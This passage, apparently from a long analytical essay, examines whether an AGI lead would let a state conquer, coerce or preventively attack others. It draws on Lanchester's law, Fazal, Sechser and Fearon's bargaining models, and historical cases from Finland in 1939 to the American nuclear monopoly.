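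ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the researchers' example of 300 excellent autonomous fighters, each nine times as effective as its opponents, against 950 cheaper drones. Under Lanchester's square law, the better aircraft have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheaper ones have 950², or 902,500, so the cheaper force wins with about 300 drones left. The nine-to-one ratio comes from Germany's first jet fighter and the American propeller aircraft it faced in 1945, and the researchers think it is probably about as large an advantage as anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent. They estimate that a J-20, a crewed Chinese stealth jet, might cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. If both sides spent the same amount, each J-20 would have to be 4.7², or about 22, times as effective as a robotic fighter to break even.

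This helps a lagging state only if it can afford nearly as many drones as the leader. If the leader builds ten times as many, each of the lagging state's drones must be a hundred times as effective as one of the leader's to match the leader's force. The nine-to-one ceiling also does not apply to opponents with very unequal capabilities. At Omdurman, the deaths implied a ratio of several hundred to one.

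Hiding their forces may protect weaker states better. The RAND researchers imagine "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate decoys and false radio traffic and move real forces when no satellite was overhead. They observe that combining reports from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every large case quickly. A superintelligence would face the same difficulty, and it could not analyse information it did not have. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and an approximate answer is often good enough to aim a missile. Decoys also protect less against an attacker rich enough to shoot at all of them.

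The best argument that AI would make conquest easy is that machines could replace soldiers. Strong states have often stopped short of conquest because they would not send enough people or accept enough deaths. More than 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam before the United States left. An autonomous aircraft needs no pilot training, can be stored for years like a missile, and no pilot dies when it is shot down. An army of such machines would be limited by factories and energy instead of by the number of young people willing to fight. In Fearon's model, the strong side would then lose less by fighting, so it could also demand more in peace.

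The war in Ukraine gives some support to both views. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who met drone developers and pilots there in early 2024, explains in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that most of the drones had remote pilots and were useless without a communications link. Both armies have since flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, but these usually need pilots too. Machines have begun to take over some of the infantry's work. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots, and in July 2025 another Ukrainian brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines.

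Yet drones have mostly made attacking harder, because anyone who moves in the open near the front is likely to be seen and hit. Russia has more than three times Ukraine's population, and at the end of 2025, after almost four years of full-scale war, it held only about a fifth of the country. But both armies have plenty of drones, and Ukraine has rich foreign backers. Nobody has yet seen a war in which only one side had large autonomous forces.

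### Holding the territory

The United States failed to remake Afghanistan and Iraq despite its firepower, as Weisiger notes. It lacked people on the ground. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual suggested 20 to 25 soldiers and police for every 1,000 residents. By that standard, occupying a country of 40 million people would take at least 800,000 soldiers and police. At its peak in Iraq, the United States had about six troops for every 1,000 Iraqis, not counting allied and Iraqi forces.

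Machines might make up the difference, but no army has yet occupied a hostile country mainly with machines, so the evidence comes from analogy. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and perhaps twice as many informants in a country of 16 million. Together that is 16 or 17 for every 1,000 people, not far below the American standard for an occupation. Much of their work was listening to calls, opening letters and writing reports, which AI could do for very little money. But the Stasi worked for a government that already controlled the courts, schools and employers, and a new occupier would not control them at first.

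The authorities in Xinjiang, in western China, have used cameras, phone searches and software that flags suspicious people, and they say no terrorist attack has taken place there since 2016. But they also hired large numbers of police and detained very many people, so nobody can tell how much the software contributed. The Israeli army's use of facial recognition at checkpoints in the West Bank is a closer parallel to conquest because it is part of a military occupation, but the army still needs soldiers at the checkpoints.

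Israel's border with Gaza is a warning against relying on such systems. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to knock out cameras and remotely controlled guns along the fence, and its fighters then crossed and killed about 1,200 people. The fence failed quickly without this equipment, and there were too few soldiers nearby to compensate. It contained a territory from outside rather than policing it from within, so the comparison is inexact. But an automated occupation with almost no people to back it up might fail in the same way, although a leading state could perhaps send replacement machines within hours.

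Surveillance can find rebels, but it doesn't make people cooperate. Weisiger doubts that AI could write messages that persuade people to act against their basic interests. He also thinks nationalist resistance might harden, because people would dismiss any conciliatory message as the enemy's AI propaganda. This is plausible but untested, and an occupier may be content with obedience. AI might also do the work of administrators. According to MacDonald, colonial conquerors did best where they could recruit local elites, but an occupier whose AI systems could collect taxes and run the power grid would need such people much less.

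Few occupations have achieved their long-term political aims, according to political scientist Tanisha Fazal in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022). She also reports that about half of the states that lost their independence by force since 1816 later regained it, and that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of which ones did. But some of these states relied heavily on outside powers. Norway and Ethiopia regained their independence in the 1940s because other countries defeated Germany and Italy. If nobody could defeat the leading state, resistance movements would have to win by themselves.

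### Can an occupier make a profit?

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, found that ruthless occupiers could successfully exploit industrial societies, contrary to the common belief that conquest no longer pays because modern economies depend on willing, educated workers. His cases include Germany's occupations in both world wars, the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. People in an industrial economy are easier to coerce because they depend on wages, rations and railways that the occupier can cut off, and because they have more to lose by resisting. Liberman estimates, conservatively in his view, that a conquered country is worth half as much economically as a committed ally. Conquest did not pay in some cases because the occupier lacked the will or the time, the territory was too poor, or strategic aims took priority over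 profit.

France is the most striking example. From 1940 Germany charged it 20 million reichsmarks a day, supposedly to cover the costs of the occupying army. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* calculates that the payments required a 16 per cent cut in French consumption for twenty years, and describes them as one of the largest international transfers on record. But that figure measures France's loss, and any estimate of Germany's profit would have to subtract the cost of the war, which Germany lost.

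The political scientist Stephen Brooks argued in *Producing Security* (2005) that production has changed too much since then for such cases to be a good guide. Multinational companies now spread the production of a single product across many countries, so a conqueror gets only one part of the chain. The most advanced industries also depend on skilled people and foreign investment, which an occupation is likely to drive away. Brooks's argument concerns conquest among the most advanced economies, and it applies much less to a poor country with a valuable mine.

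Taiwan's chip factories fit Brooks's argument well, because they depend on Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. In 2022 Mark Liu, then chairman of the chipmaker TSMC, said that nobody could control the company by force, since an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate. But these obstacles might not stop a state with AGI. Its AI systems could replace the engineers who fled, and in time it could make the missing machines and chemicals itself. However, a state able to do all this could also build its own factories, so seizing another country's would only save it time.

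### If labour loses its value

In most rich countries, more than half of national income goes to workers. If machines could do nearly all their work more cheaply, an occupier would gain little from the method Liberman describes, which is to keep people working and take much of what they make. The population would become mainly a cost, since the occupier would have to police and feed it. A strike would do the occupier little harm.

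Land, energy, minerals and chip factories might become more valuable, because machines need them. Brooks's obstacles mostly do not apply to natural resources, since a lithium deposit stays in place even if workers and foreign investors leave. An occupier also might not need to hold a whole country. It could seize a mine, or a stretch of desert for solar panels, fence it, guard it with robots, and leave everyone outside to govern themselves. If people lived on the land it wanted, it would have less reason than earlier conquerors to let them stay, because it would no longer need their labour. Fazal notes that states trying to annex territory often attack civilians indiscriminately to subdue an area or even empty it.

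Chip factories are a worse prize than land because they are easy to ruin. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells as they left Kuwait in 1991, and crews put out the last fire within the year. A wrecked chip factory could take several years to rebuild, and its designs might be obsolete by then.

A fast-growing leader would also gain less from seizing anything it could make at home. Suppose a country produces 2 per cent as much as the leading state, whose output doubles every year. Seizing everything the country produced would give the leader about as much as ten days of its own growth. This very poor return on a war is one reason the leader might outgrow everyone else instead. But growth does not create more land or copper, so these could become the leader's scarcest resources.

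A state made very rich by AI could still buy the resources it wanted. It could offer the owners of a desert far more than they had ever earned from it, using only a small share of its wealth. War would be tempting mainly if the owners refused to sell at any price, or if a rival was about to get the resources first, as European governments feared in Africa in the 1880s. No one has measured how valuable particular resources would become after AGI, so this is a guess about incentives.

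The political scientist Paul Poast, writing in War on the Rocks, expects territory to remain valuable and states to keep fighting over it. But profit may not be their motive. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, conclude that neither the material value of disputed land nor the ethnicity of its people largely explains why states have tried to seize it since 1945. They argue that governments and officers more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it", and that many attempts came from military officers hoping to advance their careers. A leading state might therefore seize land that was worth nothing to it.

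### Conquest since 1945

States take territory from each other by force much less often than they used to. Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, attributed this to a norm, or shared standard of behaviour, against using force to change borders. He counted 93 wars over territory between 1648 and 1945, and about 80 per cent of them moved a border. Only about 30 per cent of the 40 wars he counted between 1946 and 2000 did so. He found no major success in taking territory by force after 1976. He warned that his lists for the two periods used different criteria for including a war, and he did not claim that the comparison was statistically significant.

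His figures for successful conquest leave out the many attempts that failed. In *Territorial Integrity Treaties, Uti Possidetis, and Armed Conflict over Territory*, Hensel, Allison and Khanani (2006) argue that 40 wars over territory in 55 years are hard to reconcile with a norm against such wars. Thirteen of them began after 1975, when the norm was supposedly at its strongest. However, Hensel and Frederick found in *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims* that as the norm strengthened, states made fewer new claims and settled fewer existing ones by conquest. The norm may therefore have had some effect, though it is hard to separate from the effects of other changes after 1945, including nuclear weapons.

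Countries have almost stopped disappearing. Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, even though there were only about a third as many states as now, and about a quarter of all states died violently. Fazal reports in *State Death* that nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 no longer do. She found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival. States caught between two rivals were much more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take them. If the United States and China both pulled far ahead of everyone else, the countries between them might be in the most danger.

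Violent state death became very rare after 1945 but did not end. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq tried to absorb Kuwait in 1990. Fazal also counts the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, which removed governments but left borders unchanged. The Soviet Union did much the same in Hungary in 1956, as did Vietnam in Cambodia in 1978. Some of the decline in conquest therefore reflects a shift from annexing countries to replacing their governments.

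*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) found that attempts to seize part of a state remained far more common after 1945 than earlier researchers had recognised. Before 1945, conquerors often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area, usually one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and hoped to avoid a war. This tactic is known as a fait accompli. An earlier article, *By fait accompli, not coercion*, counts 112 such land grabs from 1918 to 2016, and Altman's new book draws on 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman: Taking Territory* (2026). Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was a fait accompli, while its attempt to take all of Ukraine in 2022 was much more unusual.

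Altman concludes that conquest declined because war did, and that states have been avoiding war more than respecting borders. If he is right, governments have kept their seizures small because a larger one might start a war they did not want. Lagging states should not take much reassurance from that record, because a leading state that could easily win any war would not have the same reason to limit itself to small seizures such as empty islands.

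### Would a norm restrain a state that far ahead?

In 1945 the United States had about half of the world's industrial output and the only atomic bombs, and it helped write the rule against conquest into the United Nations Charter. Fazal says the country saw enforcing the rule as important to global stability. The rule was therefore not quite an agreement among rough equals, and a state can be far ahead of all others and still prefer fixed borders.

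But the United States might stop opposing conquest. In *State Death*, Fazal warns that conquest could become common again if the United States grew weaker or stopped caring about the norm against it. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump declined to rule out using force to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, an American ally.

Other states might then try to enforce the rule against its sponsor. *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, the published version of the study by Hensel and his colleagues, finds that the norm works mostly through pressure from other states that have accepted it, and less through the treaties themselves. Sanctions and diplomatic isolation would have little effect on a state that could make everything it needed. They might work on a leading state that still depended on foreign suppliers, or whose voters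 cared about the rule.

European empires made rules for dividing other people's land among themselves well before 1945, although Goettlich notes in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* that an influential account treats the norm of territorial integrity as a product of the postwar order. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, their governments agreed on how to claim territory on the African coast, and no African ruler took part. Two leading AI powers might reach a similar understanding, each leaving the other's dependent states alone and doing as it liked with its own.

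## Can an overwhelmingly strong state get what it wants by threats?

A leading state that saw no profit in conquering its neighbours could still try coercion, which means threatening another state with harm to make it act or not act. But strong states' threats often fail. The United States threatened Iraq in 1990, Serbia in 1999 and Iraq again in 2003, and each time the target refused and a war followed. In Fearon's bargaining model, such threats should work well, because a state that would almost certainly lose a war should give up a great deal to avoid one.

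### Deterring and compelling

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence. Deterrence aims to stop a state from doing something, such as invading a neighbour. Compellence aims to make it change what it is doing or give up something it has, such as a province or a weapons programme. Most scholars think compellence is harder. A state that gives in to a deterrent threat can stay where it is and claim it never meant to move. Giving in to a compellent threat means handing something over, often in public, which is humiliating and may invite another demand.

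Schelling pointed out that the threat "One more step and I shoot" works only on somebody who expects to be safe if he stops. The target of a demand therefore has to believe that refusing will bring punishment and that complying will keep it safe, and it may have good reason to doubt the second. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave in to Soviet threats in the autumn of 1939 and accepted Soviet bases, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme after seeking assurances that the United States would not press for his removal, but eight years later the United States joined a military intervention against him.

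*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, argues that greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so. In March 2018, they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine that China was demanding recognition of its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. Some respondents read that China had the stronger forces in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam over different islands, and others that it had later made further demands. Respondents found a stronger China's threats more believable and its promises less believable, though a record of keeping bargains made the promises more believable. These were ordinary citizens of a superpower answering questions about other countries' islands, so their answers are only weak evidence of how a small country's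 government would react to a threat against itself.

### Goliath's Curse

The political scientist Todd Sechser argued in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) that a target that expects more demands might refuse the first one to look tough. His later chapter, *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, contains a model with two disputes, and invented numbers show how it works.

Suppose the stake is worth 100. The strong state would win a war for it 60 per cent of the time and would lose 10 in the fighting. It does not know whether its target is resolute or reluctant. A resolute target counts its losses from war as 10, so war is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to it, and it would give up as much as 70 to avoid fighting. A reluctant target counts its losses as 30, so war is worth only 10 to it, and it would give up as much as 90.

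If the two states would never have another dispute, the strong state could demand 90 and a target reluctant to fight would concede it. But suppose there is an even chance of a second dispute over an equally large stake. A target that conceded the first time has revealed its reluctance and will face the same demand again, while one that fought looks resolute and will face a demand for only 70. Conceding leaves the reluctant target 10 now and an average of 5 later, a total of 15. Fighting is worth 10 now and an average of 15 later, a total of 25, so the target fights. To prevent this, the strong state must reduce its first demand to 80 or give back 10 in some other form.

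A strong state that understood this would offer the discount, and only resolute targets would fight. But strong states tend to offer too little. Sechser argues that military strength makes them more likely to underestimate how much giving in would damage the target's reputation.

His main example is Finland. In 1939 Stalin demanded a naval base, islands and a new border that would put Leningrad further from any German attack. He thought the Finns would not dare refuse, so he conceded little in the talks. They refused, and on 30 November he invaded. The war lasted just over three months and killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Finland then ceded more land than Stalin had first asked for, but it kept its independence, unlike the three Baltic states that had given in.

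Strength also leads to more refusals, even when nobody makes a mistake. In the example, the strong state does better on average with the riskier demand as long as the chance of meeting a resolute target is below 50 per cent. If it would lose only 2 from a war instead of 10, it would take the risk up to a 62.5 per cent chance. A state that would lose less from a war is therefore refused more often, though it also gains more on average.

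This changes when the gap in power becomes extreme, because nobody can demand more than the whole stake. With the 95 per cent chance of victory from the earlier bargaining example, a reluctant target would surrender all 100 rather than fight a war worth −25 to it, and a resolute one would surrender 98. A reluctant target that fought to look resolute would lose 25 to save 2 in each later dispute. It would need at least 13 more disputes to come out ahead, so few governments would try this bluff.

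Cebul and colleagues doubt that reputation is needed to explain why targets refuse. They think a target may refuse because it expects the strong state to make more demands whether or not it gives in, so it might as well keep what it has for as long as it can. If they are right, a wider gap in power would not solve the leading state's problem, because the stronger it became, the less other states would believe that it would stop making demands.

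### Threats since 1918

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) covers 210 compellent threats, in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change and threatened military force if it refused. The target complied in full 41.4 per cent of the time. Sechser counts partial compliance as failure.

| Who made the threat | Threats | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
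| A state that spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| A state that spent less than the target | 47 | 59.6% |
| A nuclear-armed state, against one without nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| A state that also mobilised or displayed its forces | 162 | 50.0% |
| A state that did not | 48 | 12.5% |

Studies of deterrence have found success rates of 50 to 59 per cent. This fits the view that compellence is harder than deterrence, although Sechser calls the comparison tentative.

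The first two rows do not show that weakness makes threats more effective. A state with the smaller military budget probably makes threats only when it has some special reason to expect success, which may be why there are so few such threats. Strong states can be less careful about when they make threats. They also sometimes make demands they hope the other side will reject, as Austria did to Serbia in July 1914. Sechser includes such threats because their insincerity is often clear only afterwards. His comparisons do not control for the size of the demand or anything else, and they treat a state that spends slightly more than its target the same as one that spends a hundred times more.

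The data also leave out states that gave in before anyone threatened them. Sechser thinks this matters less for compellence than for deterrence, because it is hard to hint at a demand for a specific action. But a government next to an overwhelmingly strong state may need little hinting to work out what its neighbor wants. During the Cold War, Finland avoided foreign policies that would anger the Soviet Union, mostly without receiving ultimatums.

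Suppose a leading state wants something from each of 100 weaker ones, and 80 agree as soon as they learn what it wants. The leader threatens the other 20, and eight of them give in. A dataset of threats would show a success rate of 40 per cent, yet the leader would have got what it wanted from 88 of the 100 states without fighting. It might then use force against the remaining 12 to get the same from them. Strong states may therefore usually get what they want, despite the low success rate of their threats.

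A Stanford dissertation, *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, uses more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue American presidents' compellent threats and mobilisations since 1970. Its results cast doubt on theories based on reputation, including Sechser's, and on their main rival, which is based on assurances.

### Demands that a government might not survive

Weak states resist the United States mostly when its demands threaten their survival, according to Phil Haun's *Coercion, Survival and War* (2015). Haun argues that a state facing such a demand will resist for as long as it has the means. He examined 30 crises between the United States and much weaker states from 1918 to 2003. The United States chose coercion in 23 of them, and coercion failed in about half of those.

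This explains some refusals that otherwise look foolish. In March 2003 George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. Saddam was very likely to lose a war, but complying would certainly have ended his rule. In the bargaining model, a ruler who values the stake that highly gives little weight to the damage of war, so he resists even when his chance of winning is very low. Saddam's subjects might have weighed the damage very differently.

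But rulers do sometimes give up power under threat. In 1994 the leaders of Haiti's military government agreed to step down when American paratroopers were already in the air. The general in charge went into exile in Panama, and the US government agreed to rent his houses. An offer like that may succeed where a threat alone would fail, if the ruler trusts it. Whether a demand threatened a regime's survival is also partly a matter of interpretation, and a historian who knows that the regime resisted may be more likely to conclude that its survival was at stake.

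If Haun is right, a leading state could probably use threats to get mining rights, votes at the United Nations or lower tariffs. It would have more trouble getting another government to close its AI programme or let foreign systems run its police. That government might reasonably think that if it gave in to either demand, it could never refuse another.

### Punishment below the level of open war

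AI might give a leading state ways to hurt others without invading or bombing them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage that would let a state subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. Its examples include advanced drones, devices that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck all of a country's critical infrastructure. The paper distinguishes this from a "strategic monopoly", which would also cancel out rivals' nuclear weapons. It does not show that any of its examples would work against a prepared opponent.

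Cyberattacks have so far been a poor way to make demands. In December 2015, hackers whom the United States later identified as Russian military officers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, and Ukraine did not change its policies. Stuxnet, an American and Israeli operation, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Neither attack came with a public demand, so they were closer to sabotage than to compellence. A state that wants to compel another has to admit what it is doing, at least in private, and so loses much of the benefit of secrecy.

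Such threats are also hard to prove, because a hacker who describes the flaw he plans to exploit tells the victim what to repair. This could be a serious handicap, since Sechser found that threats rarely worked unless the state making them also displayed its forces. AI might remove this handicap. A state whose systems found new flaws every day could give one up by turning off a capital's electricity for ten minutes and then repeating its demand.

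The threatened state would have AI too. Freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and the threatened state could use them to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems if it had enough engineers and computing power. But old equipment in power stations can take years to replace, and a leading state whose AI systems were improving very quickly could do a lot of damage in a few months.

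Even a perfect cyberweapon would not solve the problem of assurance. If the leading state shut off a target's electricity, it could restore it as soon as the target complied, whereas bombing damage cannot be reversed so quickly. But the target would know that the same systems could shut the electricity off again the next week.

### Would cheaper punishment make threats work better?

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues in *Cheap Threats* (2016) that a state's threats are less effective when it would lose little by using force. A state that risks heavy losses by making a threat shows that it cares about the outcome, whereas a state that risks nothing might make the threat even if it cared little. The United States has reduced its own losses from using force by relying on drones, contractors and a volunteer army, and she thinks its enemies therefore expect it to drop a few bombs and leave.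 She calculates that American threats meant to make a target change its behaviour worked 55 per cent of the time during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards.

In his review, *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser points out that these figures come from 19 cases, and he disputes three of the Cold War successes. He argues, for example, that Syrian tanks withdrew from Jordan in 1970 because of breakdowns and fierce Jordanian resistance, not because of the American fleet. Without those three cases, the Cold War rate falls to 27 per cent and the decline almost disappears.

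He also asks why an enemy would doubt that a state would use force when doing so required almost no sacrifice. He answers that force was never that easy for the United States to use. It could sustain air strikes but not long ground wars, and in 2011 Gaddafi knew that Barack Obama had publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya. The political scientist Amy Zegart similarly argues that drones make threats more credible because a state can keep using them for so long. If AI made long campaigns easy to sustain too, a target could no longer hope that the leading state would tire and leave. When the gap in power is extreme, this argument is more persuasive than Chamberlain's.

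AI could also help a leading state judge which demands its target would accept, for example by reading a cabinet's messages. This could make its threats more likely to work, because in Sechser's model threats fail only when the strong state does not know how resolute its target is. AI could let the state aim its punishment at the few people who make the decision, too. A ruler who expected a drone to attack him if he refused would no longer be safer resisting, but the threat would work only if he also believed it would not attack him after he complied.

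When threats are easy to make, a state is also tempted to make them often, and frequent threats undermine each other. In the first numerical example, the strong state had to cut its opening demand from 90 to 80 when there was an even chance of a second dispute. If the second dispute were certain, it would have to cut the demand to 70, which is all it could get from a resolute target. A leading state that made a new demand every month would teach its targets to expect another demand each time they gave in.

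How much this would hurt the leader depends on the size of the power gap and on what the leader demanded. If the weaker state could still do serious damage in a war, a leader that could punish more easily would probably make more threats and meet more refusals. A nearly defenceless state would usually give in to modest demands, often before the leader stated them. It would still resist demands that endangered its government, and the leader would then have to decide whether to use force.

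## Would a state attack to stop another from pulling ahead or catching up?

A weak state can usually avoid a war by giving a strong one what it demands, but concessions may not be enough when the balance of power is about to change. A state that expects to be much weaker in a few years may decide to fight while it can still win, even if its rival has not threatened it. This would be a preventive war, fought to stop an expected shift in power, rather than a preemptive war, which answers an attack that seems imminent. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, believed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

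AI could prompt a lagging state to attack before its rival pulled too far ahead, or a leading state to attack before a lagging one caught up.

### Fighting now or accepting a worse peace later

Fearon explains preventive war by repeating his bargaining model over many years. Each year, a rising state and a declining state divide a stake worth 1. A payoff next year is worth only *d* times the same payoff now, so the stakes from all years are together worth 1/(1 − *d*) now. The rising state claims a share each year, and the declining state accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole stake from then on, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by *c*. The rising state would win a war this year with probability *p*₁, and from next year on with the higher probability *p*₂.

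Next year the rising state will claim as much as it can without provoking a war. It will leave its rival only what the rival could then expect from fighting, which is (1 − *p*₂)/(1 − *d*) − *c*. The most it can offer this year is the whole of this year's stake. For the declining state, peace is therefore worth at most

1 + *d* × [(1 − *p*₂)/(1 − *d*) − *c*]

and war this year is worth

(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *d*) − *c*.

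It attacks if war is worth more than peace, which simplifies to

*d* × *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *d*)².

Both states would prefer a deal in which the rising state promised to limit its future claims, but the rising state would gain by breaking that promise once it was stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can arise even if neither state is greedy or misunderstands the other.

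The formula works only if the declining state would still get something next year. If a war next year would be worth less than nothing to that state, the rising state can take the whole stake and leave it with nothing. One then has to compare the payoffs from war and peace directly.

Suppose *d* is 0.9, so the stake is worth 10 in all, and the two states are evenly matched this year. War now is worth 5 − *c* to the declining state. If the rising state's chance of winning will go up from 0.5 to 0.55 next year, a war then would be worth 4.5 − *c* to the declining state. Peace this year is therefore worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (4.5 − *c*), or 5.05 − 0.9*c*. This is more than 5 − *c* even if *c* is zero, so the declining state does not attack.

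If the rising state's chance is about to go up to 0.95 instead, a war next year would be worth only 0.5 − *c*. Unless the war were very cheap, that is below zero, so the rising state will take everything and peace is worth only this year's stake, 1. The declining state attacks if 5 − *c* is more than 1, in other words if the war would cost it less than 4. (The formula would give a limit of 35.5 here, because it wrongly lets the declining state's future share fall below zero.)

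If a war would harm the declining state more than surrendering everything in dispute would, as a nuclear war might, the state would have no reason to attack, even if it were certain to win and however fast it was losing power.

The declining state in this model fears the peace terms it will have to accept once it is weaker, rather than an invasion. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait in 1991. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had controlled Saudi Arabia's oil as well as Kuwait's, it would have had a great deal of bargaining power over the United States. A lagging state might likewise attack an AI project even if it were sure the leader would never invade. Delaney thinks other states might even welcome a rival's superintelligence if the rival could guarantee that it would share its wealth and leave them alone. But nobody could enforce that guarantee against a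 state with a decisive strategic advantage.

Fearon concludes that fear of decline made German leaders much readier to risk a war in 1914, but that it probably did not cause the war alone. They feared Russia's growing strength, and Russia could not credibly promise to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. But they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

### How fast power shifts, and who can see it

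Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism underlies several kinds of war. Bargaining fails when power shifts in a single period by more than the surplus from peace, which is the whole stake minus what the two sides could together secure by fighting.

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning still rises from 0.5 to 0.95, but by five percentage points a year for nine years. The declining state then never has a reason to attack during those years, even if war would do it almost no damage, because it loses only a little by waiting another year and the rising state can compensate it for that loss from the current year's stake. An AI lead that turned into military power over decades would therefore be much less dangerous than one that did so in a year, even if both led to the same final military advantage.

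Powell also assumes that war permanently destroys a fixed fraction of the stake, whereas Fearon treats the damage as a single loss, which matters less to a state the more it cares about the distant future. In Powell's model, if both states are very patient and war destroys 10 per cent of the stake, a shift in power of more than 11 percentage points is enough to cause war. If war destroys 30 per cent, the shift has to be more than 43 points, and if it destroys half, no shift is large enough.

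In these models, power shifts by itself and everybody sees it coming. But governments often choose to shift it, for example by building a nuclear weapon. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro show that if a rival could see every such decision, its threat to attack would prevent the shift without a war. War becomes possible when a government can build a weapon in secret and hopes to reveal it once it is finished. Its rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone, sometimes when the other state is building nothing. Debs and Monteiro's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

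Secrecy could be a worse problem with AI, because satellites cannot show which algorithms a rival's data centres are running. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that tests of AI capabilities are often wrong, and that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had compromised its forces.

Delaney thinks more openness would probably make war less likely, but he warns that a government might become more worried once it learned what its rival's systems could do. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* similarly suggests that not knowing what AGI would do might make leaders especially keen to act early, or might discourage them from taking a great risk over a danger they cannot measure.

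### Attacking to keep a lead

A state may be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Burdette and Demelash (2025) came to this view in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which applies a framework of the variables that encourage preventive war to AGI, using three scenarios for how an attack might happen. They also judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The retitled version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

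Leaders' beliefs about AI are one of the main influences on whether a state would attack. Researchers quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430* think an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect this to happen quickly and the first state's advantage to last. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma here for people who advise governments. Officials ought to know how powerful AI might become, but the more powerful they believe it will be, the more likely they are to order an attack.

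Fearon's model suggests one reason why the leader might be readier to fight. In the example above, a state whose chance of winning was about to fall from 50 per cent to 5 would attack if war cost it less than 4. Suppose a leading state's chance is about to fall by the same 45 points, from 95 per cent to 50, because its rival is catching up. War now is worth 9.5 − *c* to the leader, where *c* is what the war would cost it. If *c* is more than 5, fighting next year would be worth less than nothing, so waiting is worth only 1. The leader therefore attacks if *c* is less than 8.5, which is more than twice the limit for the state in the earlier example.

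That result depends partly on Fearon's simplifying assumption that the rising state makes take-it-or-leave-it claims. But a leader that already had AGI would also know what AGI could do, whereas a lagging state would have to attack based on a forecast. The leader could probably also attack with smaller losses.

Powell describes another motive that would mostly affect leading states. A state may go to war because it would have to spend more on deterring a rival indefinitely than on trying to eliminate the threat once. A leading state that had to watch every large data centre in the world for decades might reason this way.

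The closest precedents are the several times governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival that was about to get nuclear weapons.

#### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. American leaders knew that a Soviet bomb would weaken their position, which gave them a possible reason to attack first. Some people called for an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. In public, though, he mainly urged threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

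The United States did not attack the Soviet Union partly because it could not have won easily. It had only 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied the plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people, but that the Soviet Union would not surrender and its army could still overrun much of Western Europe. Many Americans would also have found a surprise attack repugnant, as NSC 68, a government strategy paper, noted when it rejected the idea in 1950.

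American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 their intelligence agencies considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one the following month. In Fearon's model, a state can wait until just before its advantage disappears, but only if it knows when that will be.

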